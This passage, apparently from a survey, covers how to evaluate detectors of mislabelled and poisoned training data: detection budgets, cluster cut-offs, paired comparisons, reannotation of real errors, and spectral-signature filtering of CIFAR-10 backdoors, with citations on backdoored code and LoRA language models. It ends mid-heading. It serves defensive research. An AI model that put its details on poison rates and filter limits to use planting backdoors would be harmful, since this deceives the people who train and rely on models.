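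| Dataset | Data Shapley, two clusters | GLOC, two clusters | Data Shapley, three clusters | GLOC, three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pol | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| jannis | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| law | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| covertype | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| nomao | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

With two clusters, GLOC had the best score on two of the five datasets. With three clusters, it beat Data Shapley and the three other methods compared on all five. The values were the same both times, so changing the cut-off rule was enough to move GLOC into first place on the other three datasets.

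Using three clusters instead of two improved none of the scores, and GLOC came first because its scores fell less than the others'. Zhou and colleagues infer that the other methods give intermediate values to many mislabelled examples, which then fall into the middle cluster. Data Shapley's F1 of 0.69 on the law dataset fits this explanation, because a method would get that score if its lowest cluster contained just over half of the wrong labels and no correct ones. Someone cleaning that dataset would do better with Data Shapley and two clusters.

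Zhou and colleagues used three clusters for their wider comparison on four other datasets with different shares of wrong labels, and GLOC came first throughout. They compared GLOC only with other Shapley-style methods on this task, leaving out Data-OOB, the best method for finding wrong labels in OpenDataVal. Detection rates at several fixed budgets would have shown whether GLOC ranks the wrong labels better or just produces scores that suit three clusters.

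### Fixed budgets and whole curves

With a fixed inspection budget, the result doesn't depend on how the scores are spread. *SAVA* (Kessler, Le and Nguyen, 2024) reports the share of corrupted examples in the first quarter of each ranking. SAVA is a version of LAVA that processes the data in batches, because LAVA ran out of memory on the full 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

In one test, Kessler and colleagues gave wrong labels to 30% of the images, or 15,000. A quarter of the data is only 12,500 images, so no method can find more than 83% of these errors at that budget. They nevertheless write that several methods detect "all corruptions" there, which must mean that nearly every image in the first quarter inspected was mislabelled. In another test they planted 5,000 backdoor images, 10% of the data, which would all fit within the budget. A detection rate of 80% would be close to the maximum in the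 first test, with a precision of 96%. In the backdoor test, the same rate would leave 1,000 poisoned images in the data, with a precision of 32%.

The reverse approach is to fix the detection rate and report the budget needed to reach it. *LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) planted 2,500 backdoor images in CIFAR-10, and the LAVA method found at least 80% of them by removing 20% of the training images. The paper also tested an attack with only 50 poisoned images, each of which kept its correct label, and LAVA had to remove 11,000 images to find 80% of them. LAVA therefore removed at most five images for each poison it found in the first test and about 275 in the second.

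Just and colleagues define their detection rate as the share of removed examples that are bad (precision). Their results only make sense as the share of bad examples that are removed (recall), since 80% of the 11,000 removed images cannot be poisoned when only 50 poisoned images exist. A reader who relied on the stated definition would greatly overestimate the method.

In one test in *KAIROS*, Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025) used a budget equal to the true error rate. They corrupted 20% of the examples and counted how many of these were among the 20% with the lowest values. At this budget, as many examples are flagged as were corrupted, so precision, detection rate and F1 are all equal. Random values score 20% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. The measure is convenient for researchers, but users rarely know the error rate.

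Zhu and colleagues plotted the whole detection-rate curve for their main comparisons. Their method, KAIROS, gives an example a high value if it resembles the clean reference set more than it resembles the rest of the training data, and if its label matches the prediction of a classifier trained on the clean set. KAIROS had the best curve in six of eight tests on wrong labels and noisy features, and the second best in the other two. On one poisoning attack, however, LAVA was slightly ahead of KAIROS early in the ranking. A single score would not have shown that lead, which matters to anyone who can inspect only a few examples.

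### When two curves cross

Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples are corrupted. Method A finds 300 of them in the first 500 examples it ranks and 350 in the first 2,000. Method B finds 200 in the first 500 and 475 in the first 2,000.

| | A, first 500 | B, first 500 | A, first 2,000 | B, first 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted examples found | 300 | 200 | 350 | 475 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 40% | 70% | 95% |
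| Precision | 60% | 40% | 17.5% | 23.8% |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Corrupted examples missed | 200 | 300 | 150 | 25 |

Method A is better for someone with time for 500 checks, since it finds 50% more errors than B. If a script deletes the first 2,000 examples, B is much better, because it leaves 25 corrupted examples in the data while A leaves 150. Between 500 and 2,000 checks, A finds one error in every 30 examples and B finds about one in every five or six. If both find errors at a steady rate in that range, B catches up with A after about 1,170 checks.

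When results are averaged over the two budgets, the better method depends on the measure. B has the higher average detection rate (67.5% versus 65%), but A has the higher average F1 (0.44 versus 0.39). Their average ranks are equal because each method comes first at one budget.

Average rank depends on which budgets the researcher includes. If the curves cross as described, A leads at 5% and 10% and B leads at 15% and 20%, so their average ranks are tied. Adding budgets of 25% and 30% would put B ahead if it kept its lead. Rank also doesn't reflect the size of a lead, so finding one more error than another method counts as much as finding 125 more. The area under the curve, discussed in the previous section, also averages over budgets that a particular user may never reach.

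Researchers should therefore choose the budgets before they see the results, preferably based on how much data someone could realistically check or delete. Otherwise, the developers of A could report the result at 5%, the developers of B could report it at 20%, and both could truthfully claim to have the better method. When k-means sets the cut-off, researchers should also choose the number of clusters in advance.

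### Equal information and equal computing time

Comparisons can also be unfair because some methods have more information. In OpenDataVal, most methods used the 100 validation examples, while Data-OOB used none and still found the most wrong labels. Zhu et al. supplied 300 clean examples, and Just et al. assumed every method had 10,000.

Creating a large clean set is a hidden part of the inspection budget. If people have to check 10,000 labels by hand to create it, that is as much work as inspecting a fifth of CIFAR-10's training images. Checking the first 20% of LAVA's ranking then brings the total to 20,000 checks, so a fair comparison would give a method that needs no clean set a budget of 40%. The clean set adds no work only if the examples already exist for some other purpose.

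The size of the clean set may help explain why LAVA's results differ so much between papers. Just and colleagues found that it beat every other method they tested at finding wrong labels in CIFAR-10, whereas in OpenDataVal it did about as well as random values. In the IMDB test with noisy features described above, where the budget matched the true error rate, Zhu and colleagues found that LAVA needed 9,000 clean examples to reach 77%, and KAIROS needed 30. However, Just and colleagues report that with only 500 clean examples, LAVA still beat the other methods they tested. The tests also differed in the features, the number of training examples and the cut-off rule, so the clean set may be only part of the reason.

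Researchers also give a method an advantage when they supply the true error rate, as in the SPECTRE test in the first section. Tuning a method's settings until it finds the most planted errors gives it a similar advantage, because it uses the list of errors that the method is supposed to find. Jiang and colleagues mostly kept the default settings, and warn that careful tuning could change their results.

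Reports of Data-OOB's computing time conflict. Kwon and Zou (2023), who introduced the method, measured it as 54 times faster than KNN Shapley on 100,000 examples with ten features each, while Zhu and colleagues found it about 100 times slower on CIFAR-10. KNN Shapley sorts the whole training set once for every validation example, so its time depends heavily on the size of the validation set. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that a smaller validation set would make KNN Shapley faster, though they expect it would also worsen its scores. Zhu and colleagues used only 300 validation examples. The kind of data and the models inside Data-OOB also affect the comparison. A useful report would therefore give the computing time alongside the hardware, the size of the validation set and the number of models trained.

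Jiang and colleagues tried to equalise computation by giving several methods, including Data-OOB, AME and influence functions, 1,000 trained models each. This is reasonable, but some methods benefit more than others from 1,000 models, so a curve of F1 against the number of models would have been more informative. Data Shapley and Beta Shapley took far longer to run than the other methods, while LAVA and KNN Shapley were the fastest on most datasets.

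Kwon and Zou developed Data-OOB, the method that did best at finding wrong labels in OpenDataVal, and they also helped create the benchmark. Other groups partly confirm the result. Zhu and colleagues found Data-OOB competitive on wrong labels, and Kessler and colleagues found that it detected them consistently in CIFAR-10. Both groups also found that it did badly on some planted attacks.

A fair comparison must also distinguish between methods that share a name. The influence functions in OpenDataVal estimate how an example changes validation accuracy, so their weak result is little evidence about self-influence, which Koh and Liang used in the Enron experiment. Just and colleagues avoided this confusion by testing two versions of TracIn, one based on validation loss and the other on training loss. The validation version was far better at finding their backdoor images.

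### Repeated runs and paired differences

Scores vary from run to run even with the same settings. Each run may use different corrupted examples, a different training set or different initial model parameters, and methods such as Data Shapley also sample at random. Just and colleagues argue that training randomness is a particular problem for methods that score examples by retraining a model, because an example's real effect can be smaller than the chance variation in accuracy. LAVA doesn't retrain a model to score examples, but Zhu and colleagues point out that the transport problem it solves can have several equally good solutions, which may give different scores.

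Jiang and colleagues ran each experiment 50 times and drew 95% confidence intervals, while Kessler and colleagues used five runs and reported one standard deviation, so readers can't compare the error bars by eye. For the same variation between runs, a 95% interval from 50 runs would extend little more than a quarter of a standard deviation on each side of the average. The interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average, while the standard deviation shows how much one run can differ from another. Someone who will clean a dataset only once needs to know how much runs differ.

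When two methods work on the same corrupted data, the difference between them in each run is more informative than their separate averages. Suppose they have these detection rates at a fixed budget:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 62% | 70% | 55% | 66% | 58% | 62.2% | 6.0 |
| Method B | 59% | 68% | 52% | 64% | 54% | 59.4% | 6.7 |
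| A minus B, in points | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

A won every run, by an average of 2.8 points. Separate error bars would overlap almost completely because each method's results vary by more than six points. But some runs were harder for both methods, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared difficulty. The standard error of the average difference is 0.8 divided by the square root of 5, or about 0.4 points, which is small compared with A's lead.

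This works only if both methods use the same corrupted examples, the same clean set and, where possible, the same random starting point in each run. The spread of the paired differences is especially important for tiny leads, such as the 0.05% by which f-INE beat TracIn on mislabelled digits, because without it nobody can tell whether such a lead would hold up in another round of training.

### Finding more errors and improving the model

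Even in a fair comparison, the method that finds the most errors may not produce the best model. Zhu and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the training examples in STL-10, a set of photographs, and in IMDB, a set of film reviews. KAIROS was particularly good at finding the wrong labels in STL-10. But when they deleted the lowest-valued examples and retrained the model, KAIROS, Data-OOB and KNN Shapley raised its accuracy by similar amounts. On IMDB, they could delete the 30% of examples that any method except DVRL valued lowest without reducing accuracy. Differences between detection-rate curves can therefore disappear after retraining, because a model can still be accurate when some wrong labels remain and some clean examples have been deleted.

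A method can also miss errors because they do no harm. Zhang and colleagues added training points with random labels to a small dataset, far from the points on which they tested a nearest-neighbour classifier. All the added points had a Banzhaf value of zero, since they had practically no effect on the predictions. Ranked by value, they would tie with clean points that also make no difference, and sit above any clean point that does slight harm. They would count as misses on a detection-rate curve, but someone who cared only about accuracy on those test points would have no reason to find them.

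## Naturally occurring label errors: measuring when the true errors are not all known

In most of the tests described so far, researchers planted the errors and kept a list of them, so they could count how many each method found. No such list exists for mistakes that people or web crawlers made while labelling the data. Someone has to recheck the labels to create one, and how many they recheck determines what they can measure.

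### A benchmark with real errors

*Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors* (Kuan and Mueller, 2022) compared methods on four image datasets with real errors and one with planted errors. Each dataset has given labels, some of them wrong, and reference labels, which the paper used only to score the methods.

- Food-101N contains food photographs from a web crawl. People had checked about 53,000 of the labels by hand, and the benchmark leaves out the other images.
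- The Roman-numeral dataset comes from a 2021 data-cleaning competition. Kuan and Mueller checked every label themselves.
- CIFAR-10N contains CIFAR-10 images that three crowd workers labelled again. One version uses the workers' majority vote. The other, called "worst", uses a wrong label if any of the three gave one. The reference labels are the original CIFAR-10 labels.
- CIFAR-10S is CIFAR-10 with 20% of its labels randomly changed.

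These references are not equally reliable. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* confirmed errors in only 0.54% of CIFAR-10's test labels, so the original labels are probably a good standard. The "worst" version contains real human mistakes, but artificially many of them, because choosing the wrong label out of three requires knowing the right one. Kuan and Mueller work for Cleanlab, whose software library contains the best methods in the benchmark. Their check of the Roman numerals was therefore not independent, although they published the results.

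All the scores use probabilities from a model that did not train on the example. Self-confidence is the probability of the given label, and ranks examples exactly as loss does. Normalized margin is self-confidence minus the highest probability of any other class. When self-confidence is 0.30, the margin is −0.35 if another class has a probability of 0.65, but +0.22 if the remaining 0.70 is spread evenly over nine classes. Confidence-weighted entropy divides self-confidence by how spread out the probabilities are, to give more weight to images that belong to none of the classes. Two other scores ignore the given label and measure the model's uncertainty.

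Kuan and Mueller reported AUROC and lift, which is the ratio D(b)/b from the spam section. They measured lift over the first 100 examples and at a budget equal to the number of errors. They argue that precision matters most in large datasets, because an analyst would struggle to review even 1% of several million examples.

The table converts the lifts for self-confidence into precision and detection rate, using results from the most accurate of the five networks tested. The error rates follow from the paper's other results.

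| Dataset | Error rate | AUROC | Precision in the first 100 | Detection rate at a budget equal to the number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10S (planted) | 20% | 0.9996 | 100% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40% | 0.991 | 100% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 0.996 | 100% | 93% |
| Food-101N | 18% | 0.922 | 92% | 70% |
| Roman numerals | 13% | 0.835 | 76% | 53% |

The raw lifts over the first 100 examples are 11.10 for the majority-vote labels and 2.49 for the "worst" labels, although all 100 examples were errors in both cases. The highest possible lift is one divided by the error rate, so raw lifts are not comparable between datasets with different error rates.

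No score was best everywhere. On Food-101N, entropy, which ignores the given label, had 99% precision over the first 100 images, better than self-confidence. At the larger budget, it found only 52% of the errors, compared with 70% for self-confidence. The most confusing images in a web crawl may show none of the listed foods, so any label would be wrong, but this helps entropy only at the top of the ranking.

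### Planted and human errors in the same images

CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-10N have the same images and reference labels, so they allow a fairly direct comparison of planted and human errors. Self-confidence found 99% of the planted errors and 93% of the human errors in the majority-vote labels, a small difference. The results on Food-101N and the Roman numerals are much worse, but the images and the model's accuracy also differ, so the type of error is only one possible reason.

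Methods that set their own cut-off did much worse on human errors. One of the confident-learning filters estimates how many labels in each class are wrong. It found 99.8% of the planted errors but only 63% of those in the majority-vote labels, where it flagged about 2,900 images although about 4,500 were wrong. It found 48% of the errors in Food-101N and 28% of those in the Roman numerals. A simpler rule, which flags every label that differs from the model's top prediction, found 95% of the majority-vote errors with 91% precision. Both methods found more than 99% of the planted errors, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the difference.

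Human errors also tend to fall on different images from planted errors. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 for finding errors in the majority-vote labels, but 0.35, worse than chance, for finding the planted errors. People make more mistakes on images that are hard to recognise, and a model tends to be uncertain about those too, whereas errors planted at random affect clear and unclear images alike.

Planted errors may leave out the most common kind of mistake. In object detection, a label is a box around each object and the object's class. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people annotate four datasets again and compared the results with the original labels. In 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they found 16,219 missing boxes and 254 wrong classes. They report that error detectors that had done well on planted errors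 struggled to achieve high precision and detection rates on these real ones.

### Why random flips are easier to find

Suppose a dataset with ten classes includes 1,000 similar photographs of tigers, and a model learns to give each label a probability equal to its frequency among them. If 100 of the labels are random errors, each of the nine wrong classes appears about 11 times. The model gives "tiger" a probability of 0.90 and each wrong label about 0.01, so the errors are easy to find.

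If all 100 wrong labels are "cheetah", that label gets a probability of 0.10. The errors still rank as more suspicious than the correct labels, but they are harder to tell apart from unusual images that are labelled correctly. If 600 of the photographs are labelled "cheetah", the wrong label has a probability of 0.60 and the right one 0.40, so the correct labels look more suspicious than the errors. The mistaken labelling conventions in RVL-CDIP had this effect. The plausible wrong labels that Pruthi and colleagues planted to test TracIn are harder to detect than random ones, but they made up only 10% of the data.

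Label errors are also hard to identify in ambiguous images. If half of all careful annotators would call a blurred animal a cat and half would call it a dog, a good model gives each label a probability of about 0.5. No score based on the image can identify which label is wrong, and the reference label may be as arbitrary as the one in the dataset.

Systematic errors can also affect one group more than others. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, simulated this by changing labels in one direction. They used the 4s and 9s from MNIST and relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, they changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative. They then scored each training image by how much it increased the loss on misclassified test images. On MNIST, one threshold flagged almost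 90% of the changed labels and only 0.4% of the others. On the X-rays, changed labels also tended to have higher scores, but their scores overlapped much more with those of the unchanged labels.

The paper illustrates one misclassified test image from each dataset. For the MNIST digit, all ten of the most harmful training images had flipped labels, compared with three of ten for the X-ray. These single cases don't give a detection rate. Jørgensen and colleagues compare the X-ray result with a base rate of 20%, but at that rate, ten images drawn at random would include three or more with flipped labels about a third of the time. The true base rate was lower because they flipped only positive labels. If there were equal numbers of positive and negative images, it would be 10%, and the chance of drawing three or more would be about 7%.

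The contrast also provides little evidence about natural errors, because both sets of labels were flipped at random within one class. X-rays are harder to classify than digits, the X-ray network was deeper, and the influence calculation covered only its last layer. Some of the other seven X-rays may have been mislabeled originally, but this was not checked.

### Inconsistent tests

There is little agreement on how to test these methods. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) counted over 40 datasets and 47 model designs across more than 50 papers on learning with wrong labels. Some reported F1, others precision or detection rate, and others only the accuracy of the final model. Some planted errors in up to 80% of the labels, which *AQuA* criticises as unrealistic.

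Goswami and colleagues compared four detectors on images, text, tables and time series, with label errors planted at rates of 2%, 10% and 40%. SimiFeat, which compares an example's label with those of its nearest neighbours, was the best at finding the planted errors, and confident learning was the worst. Models trained after cleaning with any of the other three detectors performed about as well as models trained without cleaning, so better detection did not clearly lead to better models.

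AQuA also concluded that uniform random errors were easier to find than errors that depend on the individual example. This fits the reasoning above, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because AQuA measured detection by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for clean and corrupted examples in proportion to their numbers. A detector that flags nothing would score 97%, 85% and 45% at the three error rates, or 75.8% on average. With uniform errors, the AUM detector scored between 73% and 76% on all 16 datasets, so it may have flagged almost nothing. With example-dependent errors, it scored between 68% and 70% on all of them. Scores this similar on such different datasets suggest that flagging nothing would have scored lower with example-dependent errors, perhaps because more labels were wrong.

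Natural errors can also distort tests that use planted errors. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples has 500 unrecorded errors and a researcher plants 200 more. A method that ranks all 700 first, in random order, would find about 57 planted errors in its first 200 examples. The researcher would report a precision of 29%, although all 200 were mislabelled.

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, propose a common test that scores each method by the share of errors it misses. The inspection budget equals the true error rate, as in one of the KAIROS tests. They ran the test on both synthetic and real errors. No method was always best, but one was consistently near the top. It averages the model's probabilities over all epochs (passes through the training data) and compares the given label with the most probable other label. This result supports the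 earlier suggestion that simple scores should draw on the whole of training, not only on the final model.

### Checking only the flagged examples

A cheaper approach is to run a detector and have people check what it flags. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* did this for ten widely used test sets. Five crowd workers judged each flagged example, and the example counted as an error if fewer than three chose the given label. On average, 51% of the flagged examples were errors.

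That percentage directly estimates precision but not the detection rate, because nobody has checked the unflagged examples. If a detector flags 1,000 examples and 500 are mislabeled, its detection rate is 100% when the unflagged examples contain no errors and 10% when they contain 4,500.

Checking flagged examples is still enough to compare two methods on the same dataset. Suppose each method flags 1,000 examples, and reviewers confirm 500 errors for the first and 400 for the second. The total number of errors in the dataset is unknown but the same for both methods, so the first method's detection rate is 1.25 times the second's.

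### Estimating the detection rate from a random check

To estimate the detection rate, reviewers also need to check a random sample of the unflagged examples. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 50,000 examples and reviewers find that 500 of those are mislabeled. They then check 490 of the 49,000 unflagged examples and find 5 mislabeled.

estimated missed errors = 49,000 × 5/490 = 500

estimated detection rate = 500 / (500 + 500) = 50%

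This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only five errors. The exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate among unflagged examples is about 0.33% to 2.37%, or 163 to 1,159 missed errors, so the detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. If the reviewers had checked 4,900 examples and found 50 errors, the estimate would be the same, but the range would narrow to about 43% to 57%. Even if they had found no errors in 490 checks, up to about 370 could remain, and the detection rate could be as low as 58%.

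The 2021 test-set audit checked for missed errors in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Confident learning had flagged 5,440 images, and crowd workers confirmed 2,916 of them as errors, about 6% of the dataset. Experts then reviewed 1,000 unflagged images, one from each class, and judged 16% of them to be mislabelled. If the same rate holds for all 44,560 unflagged images, confident learning missed about 7,130 errors and detected about 29% of the total. If the 1,000 images are treated as a simple random sample, the 95% range for the detection rate is about 26% to 32%.

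The paper states that its earlier analysis missed "around 14% of the label errors", but 14% is the share of all images with missed errors. By the paper's figures, the analysis missed about 71% of the errors, and the total error rate was close to 20%, not 6%. Flagging still helped set priorities, because the experts found errors 2.6 times as often in flagged images as in unflagged ones.

### Reviewer error and disagreement

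These ranges allow only for chance in choosing the sample and assume that the reviewers are always right. In the worked example, suppose reviewers wrongly reject 1% of correct labels. They would report about five errors among the 490 unflagged examples even if every label were correct, so a detector that had found every error would appear to have found only half of them. The same mistake rate would add about five false errors to the 500 real ones among the flagged examples, which would hardly affect precision. Any errors reported in the unflagged sample therefore need a second, independent check.

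Experts disagree too. In the ImageNet review, they independently agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest by discussion. They did not know which images confident learning had flagged, so they could not judge those images more harshly. They took an average of 67 seconds per image, compared with 5 for the crowd workers, so checking 490 images would take them about nine hours.

How a question is presented can also change the answer. The crowd workers saw the given label and the model's preferred alternative, and chose the alternative more often than the experts did, sometimes when neither was right. Penquitt and colleagues tested this effect by collecting annotations with and without a suggested class. Annotators favoured the suggestion in the Pascal VOC dataset and for COCO's kitchen objects, but hardly at all in KITTI, a street-scene dataset.

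Even careful reannotation leaves errors. Penquitt and colleagues had experts look for missing objects in random samples of 600 images from most of their datasets. The original COCO labels lacked 13.1% of the visible objects, and the new labels still lacked 6.1%. In KITTI the share fell from 41.5% to 11.6%. If a detector flags an object still missing from the new labels, a benchmark based on those labels would wrongly count a false positive.

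Confident learning's estimated detection rate also depends on what counts as an error. The experts judged 16% of the unflagged ImageNet images mislabelled, but more than half of these showed both the labelled object and the model's alternative. Only 3.2% of the unflagged images clearly belonged to the alternative class instead, which suggests about 1,430 missed errors of that kind. The crowd workers had confirmed 1,428 such errors among the flagged images, so counting only errors of this kind raises the detection rate from about 29% to 50%.

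## Spectral signatures on CIFAR-10: removing flagged images, retraining and testing the attack

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can count the poisoned examples a filter misses and test whether the attack still works. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) trained a network on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, deleted the most suspicious images and counted the poisoned ones that remained. They then retrained from scratch and tested the new network on images with and without the trigger. Several later papers use the same procedure.

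Each attack had a source class, a target class and a small trigger (a coloured pixel, an X or an L). For example, to make the network mistake airplanes for birds, the researchers stamped the trigger on 250 or 500 airplane pictures, labelled them "bird" and added them to the 5,000 real bird pictures. The paper reports these as poison rates of 5% and 10%, relative to the clean images in the target class, which is about 0.5% and 1% of the whole training set.

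### How the filter scores images

Each layer of a network converts an image into a list of numbers, called the image's features. A network with a backdoor treats the trigger as strong evidence for "bird", so the features of marked airplanes differ from those of real birds in a consistent direction.

The filter looks for this direction in each class separately. It takes the features R(x) of every image with a given label, subtracts their average R̄, and finds the direction v along which the results vary most. An image's suspicion score is its squared projection on that direction:

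score = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The filter then deletes the 1.5ε highest-scoring images from each class, where ε is an assumed upper limit on the number of poisons.

The direction of greatest variation can reveal poison because a class with two distinct groups is more spread out. Suppose a share p of the images in a class are poisoned, and Δ is the difference between the average features of the poisoned and clean images. Mixing the two groups adds p(1 − p)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates nearly all the poisoned images from nearly all the clean ones if

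‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/p

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance in any direction within either group. With 250 poisons, p is 4.8%, so the averages must be at least 11σ apart. With 125 poisons, they must be almost 16σ apart. The filter may still work when the gap is smaller, but the formula shows why rarer poison is harder to find.

### Attack success before and after filtering

The table gives some of the paper's results, ordered by how well the attack worked before filtering. The last column is the ASR of a network trained only on clean data.

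| Target class | Poisons planted | ASR before | Poisons left | ASR after | Clean accuracy after | ASR of clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.20% | 57 | 2.00% | 92.64% | 1.20% |
| Cat, first attack | 250 | 83.30% | 24 | 0.20% | 92.24% | 0.10% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.80% | 10 | 0.10% | 92.61% | 0.30% |
| Bird, same trigger | 500 | 89.80% | 7 | 1.50% | 92.68% | 1.20% |
| Cat, second attack | 250 | 98.60% | 0 | 8.30% | 92.79% | 8.00% |
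| Deer | 250 | 99.30% | 0 | 1.10% | 92.68% | 1.00% |

In the first bird attack, the filter found 193 of the 250 poisoned images (77%), and the remaining 57 were too few to keep the backdoor working. In these rows, the filter missed more poisoned images when the attack was weaker before filtering. This makes sense because the filter relies on features the network learned from the trigger, and a network that has learned the trigger less well gives a weaker signal.

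### The full protocol

A complete filter-and-retrain test has six steps:

1. Train a network on clean data and record its clean accuracy and ASR as a baseline.
2. Train a network on the poisoned data and confirm that the attack works.
3. Run the filter and count the poisoned and clean images it removes.
4. Train a new network on the remaining images from random starting parameters, because the old network already contains the backdoor.
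5. Measure ASR on triggered test images from outside the target class, and clean accuracy on ordinary test images.
6. Repeat with different random seeds, triggers and pairs of classes.

Without the second step, a filter could get credit for stopping an attack that had already failed. Tran and colleagues count an attack as successful if its ASR is about 90% or higher, so the first bird attack doesn't meet their standard. When they used VGG, another kind of network, 250 poisons were often too few to install a backdoor. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the detector of that name, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with fewer poisons. With 31 poisons and a one-pixel trigger, ASR was only 7.5% without any filter.

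Clean accuracy shows whether the filter removed too much useful data. The clean network scored 92.67%, and every retrained network in the table is within half a percentage point of that. But clean accuracy is an average over ten classes, so a five-point drop on birds alone would lower it by only half a point. The target class therefore needs its own accuracy figure.

### Why zero is the wrong target

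The filter removed all 250 poisons in the second cat attack, and the ASR of 8.30% after retraining was close to the clean network's 8.00% on the same kind of test image, so it is little evidence that part of the backdoor survived. The source class was probably dog, since cats and dogs are one of the paper's class pairs and networks often confuse them. If so, a network without a backdoor would still mistake about 80 of 1,000 dogs for cats.

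We shouldn't expect removing poison to correct those ordinary mistakes. To reach zero, the retrained network would have to distinguish dogs from cats better than the clean network does, or predict "cat" too rarely. The second is a side effect of deleting too many images from the target class, as probably happened with SCR in the first section.

The clean network's rate is therefore the right target, and subtracting it gives the share of the attack's effect that remains:

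remaining effect = (ASR after − clean rate) / (ASR before − clean rate)

The remaining effect is 0.3/90.6, or 0.3%, for the second cat attack and 0.8/73.0, or 1.1%, for the first bird attack. Both are tiny, but the bird attack has the larger remaining effect even though its ASR after filtering is lower. A fixed threshold can also be misleading. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) compares filters by whether they reduce the ASR below 1%, but even the clean network would fail this test on the second cat attack.

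### Which test images count

The attack success rate (ASR) must exclude images that already belong to the target class, because predicting their correct label would count as a successful attack. Suppose the target class is bird and a researcher adds the trigger to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 1,000 of which are birds. A network with no backdoor that recognises 92% of the birds and mistakes 1.2% of the other images for birds would label 920 + 108 = 1,028 images as birds, giving an ASR of 10.3%.

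Tran and colleagues avoided this by testing only on the 1,000 images of the source class. For an attack with one source class, that test measures the effect the attacker wanted. Adding the trigger to images from all nine other classes gives a figure that is not directly comparable, because the network may have learned to respond to the trigger only on airplanes.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?*, tested spectral signatures on models that summarise computer code and measured "attack success rate under defence". They ran the filter on the test inputs as well as the training data. The measure is the share of all triggered test inputs that the filter misses and for which the retrained model gives the attacker's output. If the filter caught 96% of triggered inputs, the rate would be at most 4%, even if the model still had a fully working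 backdoor. This is a reasonable measure for someone who will keep the filter running after training, but it does not show whether retraining removed the backdoor.

### Sampling error on 1,000 images

The first bird attack ended with an ASR of 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for the clean network. On 1,000 test images, that is 20 mistakes against 12. The standard error of a rate r measured on n images is

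√(r(1 − r)/n)

which gives 0.44 percentage points for the first rate and 0.34 for the second. If the two samples were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.44² + 0.34²), or 0.56 points. The observed difference of 0.8 points is only 1.4 times as large, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.9 points. So the result is compatible with no surviving backdoor, but also with a small one.

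Since both networks were tested on the same images, a paired comparison would be more informative. If all 12 images that fooled the clean network were among the 20 that fooled the retrained one, the networks would differ on eight images, and all eight would have fooled only the retrained network. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If no image fooled both networks, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a fifth of the time. The paper reports only the totals, so readers cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

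More test images would help, but CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 per class. Even with a much larger test set, the results would cover only two networks, and another training run could give different rates.

### Variation between training runs

One deer attack in the paper's full results ended with an ASR of 2.60%, compared with 1.10% for the clean network, although only one poisoned image remained. This gap is nearly twice that of the bird attack with 57 poisoned images left. The one remaining image probably didn't cause it, since Hayase and colleagues found an ASR of only 0.1% with 15 poisoned images and a one-pixel trigger. The full results contain 36 such comparisons, so one gap of this size could easily be due to chance or to ordinary differences between trained networks.

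Repeating the training with different seeds matters less when an attack is strong. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with five random seeds, and ASR varied by less than half a point for three of the four attacks. Repeats may matter more after filtering, because the remaining poison could be close to the minimum the attack needs. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which poisoned small add-on modules for language models, ASR rose from 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples to 100% with 25. The paper notes that single runs cannot distinguish a sharp threshold from random variation between seeds. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) reports that an attack can succeed with one seed and collapse with another.

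Hayase and colleagues trained only one network after each filter, which can make changes in ASR misleading. In two of their attacks with 125 poisons, the spectral-signature filter removed no poison. After retraining, ASR rose from 62.7% to 83.4% for the attack with a one-pixel trigger, but fell from 61.6% to 34.8% for the one that spread the trigger over three pixels. Hayase and colleagues attribute the rise to the removal of clean images, but random variation in training is at least as plausible, given that ASR moved in opposite directions. Judged by ASR alone, the filter would seem to have partly worked against the three-pixel attack.

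Results also depend on training time and the choice of classes. When *Incompatibility Clustering* trained the final network for 200 epochs instead of 100, spectral signatures succeeded in 9 of 24 tests instead of 1. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) ran 100 trials per experiment and found that attack success depended heavily on the pair of classes. If an attack works half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points with 10 trials and 5 points with 100.

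### The assumed number of poisons

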